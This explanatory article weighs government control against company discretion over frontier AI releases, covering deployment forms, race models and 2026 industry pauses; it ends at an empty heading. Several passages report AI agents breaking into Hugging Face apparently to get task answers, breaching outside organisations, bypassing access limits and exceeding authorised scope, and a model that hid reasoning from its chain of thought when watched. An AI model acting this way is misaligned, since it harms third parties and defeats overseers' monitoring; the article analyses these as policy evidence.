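# Government control of AI deployment versus leaving the pace to private companies

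## Who decides when an AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, so a model can be at the frontier when it comes out and well behind it a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building such models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft build them too, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

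AI companies largely decide for themselves when to release a new model. Congress has passed no law requiring them to ask permission, although the US government now reviews some models before release under Executive Order 14409. Whether the decision should stay with the companies is still debated in politics, partly because the companies keep raising the question. On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay in favour of limits on their own industry, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a column on the news site Axios.

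### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, which can start well before the public hears of it. Its four forms differ mostly in how much a company can undo.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, for instance to write code or do research on the next model. The company controls the machines the model runs on and can switch it off, but it cannot undo what the model has already done. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on a set of hacking tasks in July 2026 when the agents (copies of the model working with some autonomy) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently in search of answers to the tasks. In November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new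 encryption standards. That discovery cannot be undone, although VandeHei and Allen note that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

In a limited preview, the company gives a small group of partners access to the model. It knows who they are and can revoke each partner's access individually. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026 at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad launch in July.

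With public access, anyone can use the model through an app or a paid programming interface, but the model stays on servers the company controls. The company can add safeguards after launch, close accounts or shut down the whole service. Governments can also force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Businesses that have built products on a model also lose access when it is withdrawn, so a withdrawal does more damage the longer the model has been available.

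A company cannot withdraw a model after releasing it with open weights. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training, and together with a fairly short program they make up the model. A company that releases open weights puts them online for anyone to download. Each copy then runs on the downloader's own hardware, where the company cannot shut it off. Even if the company deletes the original file, anyone with a copy can pass it on. If a tester finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the company can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the weights until the model no longer refuses harmful requests. A government could still forbid companies to sell services based on the model, which would keep it from many ordinary users, but it would have to find private copies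 before it could act against them.

A company has no more control over stolen weights than over weights it has released, so it has to guard them even if it never plans to release them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one of the main reasons for delaying its next model.

### One release, from training to launch

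OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the steps fit together. This account is from *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours. That nonprofit wants more people to work on the risks of AI, so the account comes from an advocate.

Before releasing a model, a company pretrains it by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a network and adjusting the weights until the network predicts the data well. The company then trains it further on tasks such as programming. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

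An AI company's employees can start using a model as soon as it works, and one of the most valuable uses is research on the model that will replace it. US law sets no waiting period. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Testers then examine what the model can do and how it behaves. Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. The testers also read Astra's chain of thought, a written log of its reasoning, but Astra wrote much less in it when it had information that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe.

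OpenAI decided to release the model although the tests were inconclusive, and the testers could only advise. The decision is defensible, since inconclusive tests are not evidence of danger and a company that insisted on conclusive ones might wait a very long time.

### The argument for government control

The case for moving this decision to government rests on four premises.

1. Competition makes firms deploy models sooner than they would judge safe if they had no rivals.
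2. Much of the harm from a premature deployment would fall on people outside the firm.
3. Firms cannot stop this among themselves.
4. A government can stop it, at an acceptable cost.

This can happen even when executives are not greedy or careless. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Companies may therefore all want a slowdown, he argues, without any of them wanting to slow down first. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

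Still, firms do sometimes wait. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US firms are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description, and it suggests that competition allows a firm with a lead of a few months to delay for safety by some weeks, but not much longer.

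The premise about outsiders describes what economists call an externality, a cost that the person who causes it does not pay. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose, in an invented example, that an early launch is worth $1 billion to a firm and carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident costing $300 billion, of which the firm could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The firm launches because its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, although the expected loss to everybody is $3 billion. This calculation leaves out users' gains from an early launch, and if those exceeded $2 billion, the launch would be right. Delay can also harm people, and Amodei's father died of a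 disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later.

Antitrust law makes it hard for AI firms to agree among themselves to delay releases, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks a lot like a cartel. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A voluntary agreement also doesn't bind firms that decline to join. Amodei prefers regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

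Voluntary steps do spread from one company to another, but companies may carry out only the easier parts. Anthropic promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside testers with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised.

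The last premise is the most disputed. It claims both that a government can control AI deployment and that doing so would cause less harm than it prevents. On the first claim, Amodei grants in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that Congress can take several years to act while the technology changes completely. Compliance is also hard to check. A data centre that is training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

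David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. The American Conservative similarly argues that slowing the whole field would protect the companies already ahead, including Anthropic.

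Someone who accepts only part of the list will want a different policy. If the main problem is that outsiders bear the harm, making firms pay for that harm addresses the cause directly. If antitrust law is all that keeps firms from restraining themselves, an exemption might be enough. Someone can also accept every claim about the race and still think a bad regulator would be worse.

### The argument from legitimacy

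Some people argue that a company lacks the standing to decide when to release its AI models, even if it would always choose the right moment, because the people who live with the consequences did not choose its managers and cannot remove them.

GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late* objects to what it calls a "technopolar" situation, in which technology companies in effect exercise sovereignty over their digital domains at the expense of governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that the AI race is dangerous but objects to Amodei setting its pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies concede much of this. OpenAI wrote in its federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that no single lab or company should settle the pace of AI and that democratic governments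 must determine the rules.

The argument is about who should set the pace of AI, whatever pace they choose. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but a legislature could meet the objection by debating the matter and then leaving the pace to companies. The argument also doesn't support control by just any official. The Center for American Progress objects to the Trump administration's influence over releases because Congress never authorised it and the public cannot see the rules. A president could clear one company's model and hold back a competitor's without giving reasons. The think tank wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

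Defenders of the present arrangement reply that companies do not really decide alone, because recruits, customers, investors and existing law all put pressure on them. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Investors have at least not clearly punished caution. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, after a slide the week before, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, though one day's trading amid plenty of other news is weak evidence.

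Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader version of the reply in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets are a way of learning what works, because firms try many products and business models and some visibly fail. An official who chose among them beforehand would lack that knowledge. Where AI causes problems, he would rather use broad taxes and regulations that apply to everybody than put the technology under political direction.

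These pressures exist, but they are uneven. Customers punish a company whose model fails them, but they have less reason to punish one whose model endangers strangers. The Race to the Top works best for a firm in the lead, and Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the field. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that liability for harm needs regulation beside it. Most of these pressures also do not answer the argument from legitimacy, since customers have a say in proportion to their spending and investors in proportion to their shares, and only existing law comes from the public as a whole.

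### From disclosure to ownership

"Government control" covers a wide range of measures, many of which leave the release decision with the companies. At the strict end, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The table lists the measures roughly from lightest to strictest.

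| Form of control | How it works | Who decides on release | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The firm publishes its safety procedures and test results and reports serious incidents | The firm | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| Pre-release review without a veto | A government body tests the model and recommends changes | The firm, once it has the findings or the deadline for them has passed | OpenAI's proposal for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body |
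| Audit | An outside body checks the firm's conduct against a standard, using non-public information | The firm, at the risk of penalties if it breaks the rules | Annual audits of large developers, also in OpenAI's proposal |
| Liability | Courts make the firm pay for harm after it has happened | The firm, with the possible bill in mind | Existing tort law, which Amodei wants to keep at full strength |
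| Power to block or withdraw | A government can stop a launch or reverse it if the model fails safety tests | The firm, unless the government overrules it | Amodei's plan, on the model of aviation safety |
| Licensing | No model or firm may operate without prior permission | The government | US practice since June 2026, in the view of Center for American Progress |
| Limits on pace | The law sets a waiting period or a capability that models may not exceed | The legislature or regulator sets the limit; the firm decides within it | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next; the Casar–Sanders ban |
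| State ownership | The state owns all or part of the developer | The government as owner, alongside other shareholders if its stake is partial | Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent public stake in large AI companies |

A country can combine several of these, and Amodei's programme includes most of the rows above ownership. When a control applies matters as much as how strict it is. A review that begins when a company announces a public launch would have done nothing about the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. Amodei's November proposals would therefore require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. For open-weight models, the last useful time to intervene is just before the weights go online. After that, a court can still award damages, but an order to withdraw the model cannot recall the copies people have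 downloaded.

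## Why competing firms move faster than they would choose to

The case for government control starts from the premise that competition makes firms deploy AI models sooner than they otherwise would. According to game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, whether this happens depends mostly on how much speed improves a firm's chance of winning and how much of the harm from a disaster would fall on the firm itself.

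### Two firms and one prize

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms compete for a prize worth 100 and each can be careful or fast. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm another 100. The risk of disaster is 2 per cent if both firms are careful, 10 per cent if one is fast and 20 per cent if both are. Firms moving at the same speed have even odds of winning, but a lone fast firm wins 80 per cent of the time.

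If both firms are careful, each can expect 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 from the prize, minus 0.02 × 100 for the possible disaster, which makes 47. If only one is fast, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 62, and its careful rival can expect 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 8. If both are fast, each can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 20.

| A firm's expected payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47 | 8 |
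| Firm is fast | 62 | 20 |

Going fast has a higher payoff than being careful in both columns, so both firms go fast and each gets 20, when each would get 47 if both were careful. This happens even though neither firm has misjudged the danger. A firm that slowed down alone would halve the risk of disaster, but its payoff would drop from 20 to 8.

Suppose a regulator charges a penalty to any firm that goes fast. Going fast gains a firm 15 if its rival is careful and 12 if its rival is fast, so a penalty above 15 makes caution the better choice in both cases. Both firms are then careful, neither pays the penalty, and each firm's payoff returns to 47. If the penalty is between 12 and 15, one firm goes fast and the other is careful. If it is below 12, both firms still go fast and pay the penalty.

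The result depends on how much speeding up improves a firm's chance of winning. If a lone fast firm won only 60 per cent of the time, it would get 44, less than the 47 it would get by staying careful. Its careful rival would get 26, more than the 20 it would get by speeding up too. Both firms would therefore be careful without a regulator. Advocates of government control need to show that cutting corners gives an AI firm a large advantage, as well as that AI firms compete.

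### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of an AI race, in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses any safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

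A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The equilibrium is the safety level at which no team would gain by changing its own level alone. In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team then cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but this only matters if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1.

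Teams are less cautious when there are more of them, because only the winner's shortcuts matter and each team is less likely to win. Lower enmity between teams makes them more cautious, and so does a higher µ, because shortcuts help little when skill decides the race. The table shows the results of the report's formulas for µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
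|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is then only as careful as its lead allows, so the winner of a close race is reckless. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, but strong ones tend to win. In that case, adding teams lowers the risk if skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. If skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, however, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities.

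Armstrong and colleagues suggest giving teams a stake in one another's success by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging. The rows with lower enmity show that this helps a lot in this model. But an enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption for commercial firms whose staff and customers would suffer in the disaster too. The model also has the teams choose only once, with no chance to react to each other.

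### How much faster firms go

The economist Li Gan's November 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, examines how much the race shortens AI development. Gan (2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on research into more capable models. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three own. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and a one-year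 head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how large a cut in the hazard would persuade a lab to wait one more month. If the three labs decided together, a cut of 0.25 per cent would be enough, since waiting only delays their earnings. A lab deciding alone would need 8.3 per cent. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the rest falls on the other two labs, and this raises the required cut from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. Competition for the prize adds the other 7.5 percentage points, since waiting improves the rivals' odds of winning.

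| Case | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

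The common rule in the table maximises the labs' joint payoff. Gan excludes losses to everyone else from that payoff, so the 69 months is what three selfish labs would choose if they could make a binding agreement.

If a single lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow theirs from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Making every lab spend more on safety also has a limited effect, because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. At a safety share of 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence could lower the danger but would not slow the race. Six AI and chip companies signed the Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, in September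 2026.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong that pull would have to be for labs to race that hard towards something that dangerous, but not whether real labs are racing. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent, the race adds 21 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule, rather than the 69 in the main case. If it starts below about 12 per cent, no pull, however strong, reproduces the assumed race. The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way, and it does not let labs change speed when a rival does.

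### When firms hold back on their own

Real firms watch their rivals and respond, which can change the outcome. Suppose the two firms in the first example face the same choice with every new model, no disaster prevents a next round, and each firm stays careful only as long as the other does. A firm that speeds up gains 15 once, then loses 27 in every later round because both firms now get 20 instead of 47, so a firm that cares about the future has good reason to stay careful.

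Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyze this for two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the most capable model is above the threshold, and it generally becomes more likely the further above the threshold the model is.

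When the danger is low, the firms race and earn more than they would if both kept to the safe pace. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. At levels of danger in between, either racing or keeping to the safe pace can last. Both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader that expects its rival to keep racing values racing slightly more than slowing down (0.3448 versus 0.3396), so it keeps racing.

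When the danger to profits is low, competing firms are not moving faster than they would choose to, and only outsiders have grounds for complaint. When the danger is moderate, firms are stuck in a race that both want to end, and trustworthy information about each other might be enough to end it. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes this harder. If rivals see a new model only when it is released, a firm can build up a lead before anyone responds, so in this middle range pacing survives only if that delay is short.

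At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and analyzes what happens when a firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, they continue until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. If they have a moderate amount, they might stop at once or never stop. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can backfire at first, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop.

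Information about rivals can therefore speed firms up or slow them down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing that a rival is close behind makes the leader reckless, but in Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing quickly whether a rival has slowed can keep both firms cautious. A competitor can learn both how close a rival is and whether it has slowed from a published test result. Gan raises the more radical possibility that if every lab published all its findings at once, no lab could get ahead and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published.

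In the two-firm example, the loss each firm would suffer in a disaster is too small to keep it careful, although such losses are sometimes offered as a reason to trust firms. Liability law is meant to raise this loss, which would have to exceed 287.5, almost three times the prize, before each firm stayed careful whatever the other did.

A firm with a clear lead has more room to slow down. When teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's capabilities, the leader takes every precaution once its lead exceeds e, the level of enmity between teams. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader may stop and let its rival catch up, unless safety is already so far behind that it prefers to keep racing. But the top American firms usually have a lead of a few months at most, which may not be enough for them to slow down much.

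The limited experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which pairs of people raced each other. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had, and those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

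Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' attitudes to risk would matter. Neither prediction held up. The findings about rivals and position come from a later search through the data of 338 participants, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players also risked a setback of their own in a game, whereas a lab's board would be risking a company and much else.

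### Harm to people outside the race

None of these models includes harm to people outside the competing firms. Suppose a disaster in the two-firm example also caused outsiders a loss of 1,000. Their expected loss would be 20 if both firms were careful and 200 if both were fast, but this would not change what the firms do. This harm is an externality, and it would remain even if the race ended. If the two firms merged, they would have no rival to fear, but they would still weigh only their own losses.

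The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such harm to third parties as a market failure. Firms have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. For instance, a fake intimate image harms the woman whose face appears in it, but the developer of the AI that made it loses no money.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, points out in a blog post that each company bears the full cost of its safety research while its competitors capture much of the benefit. A firm that counts only its own gain will therefore do less of this research than the industry as a whole would want.

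But a firm may not capture all the benefits that users get from an early release either, so the existence of externalities does not mean that every release comes too early. The argument for waiting is strongest for models whose worst failures would cause irreversible harm to third parties.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" rests on the hope that competition can spread caution as well as corner-cutting. In the two-firm example, a reward of more than 15 for being careful has the same effect as a penalty of more than 15 for going fast.

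A company is rewarded for caution only if buyers prefer the safer model, insurers charge less to cover it or refuse to cover the less safe one, or owners accept lower profits for a while. Otherwise, being cautious just costs the company money.

Buyers do pay for safety when they would bear the harm themselves. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that sells access to an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose reputations suffer if their chatbots give customers bad legal advice. The agencies will pay for a safer model or train it further themselves, and competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may still spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of the improvement. But the paper covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

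That limit matters because everyday errors are the ones customers notice. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, contrasts AI with the electrical goods certified by UL, an American product-testing company. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests, and the arrangement works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. Much of the risk from a frontier model falls on people other than its buyers.

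Insurers could in principle stand in for those people. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured, so an insurer that priced risk well would have great power over a developer. But CSIS also reports that insurers are backing away from AI. If they exclude it from their policies, careful developers will find it as hard to get cover as careless ones.

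Owners have mostly invested in moving fast. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years ahead. A company with such commitments needs revenue soon. Its shareholders may welcome a delay of some weeks, as Anthropic's did in November, but be unwilling to pay for one of several years.

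Good practice spreads, but slowly. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. The post accepts that competition can push developers to fix problems that annoy their customers, but argues that a race to the top does not get every developer to adopt safe enough practices, and that regulation must also lift "the floor". In the Future of Life Institute's safety ranking, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. One company with no interest in the race to the top can do a lot of damage, so the practices of the company slowest to improve matter more than the average.

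### What experts believe about competitive pressure

Many experts consider competition a serious AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied for the highest score with "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

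On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to about 7 per cent if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Saeri and colleagues say that these figures, which are averages of personal judgement, summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The survey did not specify the practical efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different policy, and the fall to 7 per cent is weak evidence about the effect of any particular one. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. When all of them could name their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

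The category also covers races between states, and the description shown to the experts said that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The survey therefore shows how bad experts think a race would be but cannot confirm that competition makes firms less careful.

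## What firms have done when left to set their own pace

Since 2023, AI companies have published promises about when they would hold a model back, and in 2026 several held something back. Their promises weakened over those years, but the companies became, if anything, more cautious in practice.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies make these promises in safety frameworks, which state the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy, which applied regardless of what other developers did, as a commitment to pause.

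Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help a team with expert backing make a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their models even against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of misuse, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. For AI that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

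Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that most worries advocates of government control.

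Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company conceded that this had not yet happened. The argument is reasonable if a rival would in fact continue, but every company in a close race can make the same argument about its competitors.

One of the people who pushed for the change pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The writer also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. A promise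 of this kind is at most a statement of intent, because the company can rewrite it at any time.

Other companies had already added similar conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements in response to a rival only if it confirms that the danger has really changed, announces the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. These clauses are evidence that three leading developers each thought competition might one day make them want to lower their standards, though not that any of them has done so.

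Testing time is a more direct sign of pressure. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may explain some of the reduction, but automated tests are less likely than human testers to find a danger that nobody thought to test for.

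### The pauses of 2026

Most of the year's pauses followed accidents. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to the company's incident report. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had then paused some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

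OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned.

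| Company and date | What prompted the step | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment; separately, its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Breaches of three organisations during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and the riskier training environments | Several weeks |
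| OpenAI, September | Agents that got past their restrictions | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Internal tests in which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public launch planned for October | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | Concern about the security of its weights, among other reasons | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

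The first three steps came after an incident, while the last two came before the model in question had harmed anyone outside the company, although the summer's accidents had surely made both companies more nervous. The difference matters because a company that stops after an accident has only shown that it can react. It also has to notice the accident, and Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

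The commercial costs are hard to measure. OpenAI's first pause did not obviously cost it much, since it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch at a time when, in Karpf's view, Anthropic was winning the race. But OpenAI might have held that model back for its customers' sake alone, because a model that does things nobody authorised is a bad product. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if a model worked well for customers but endangered other people.

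Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint, because the company was delaying a model it had not yet trained. The delay was one of the company's stricter steps, and it came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi partly agrees, but says that at other times Anthropic has not done the right thing, or has been forced into decisions by pressures that outsiders could not easily see.

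### Attempts to slow down together

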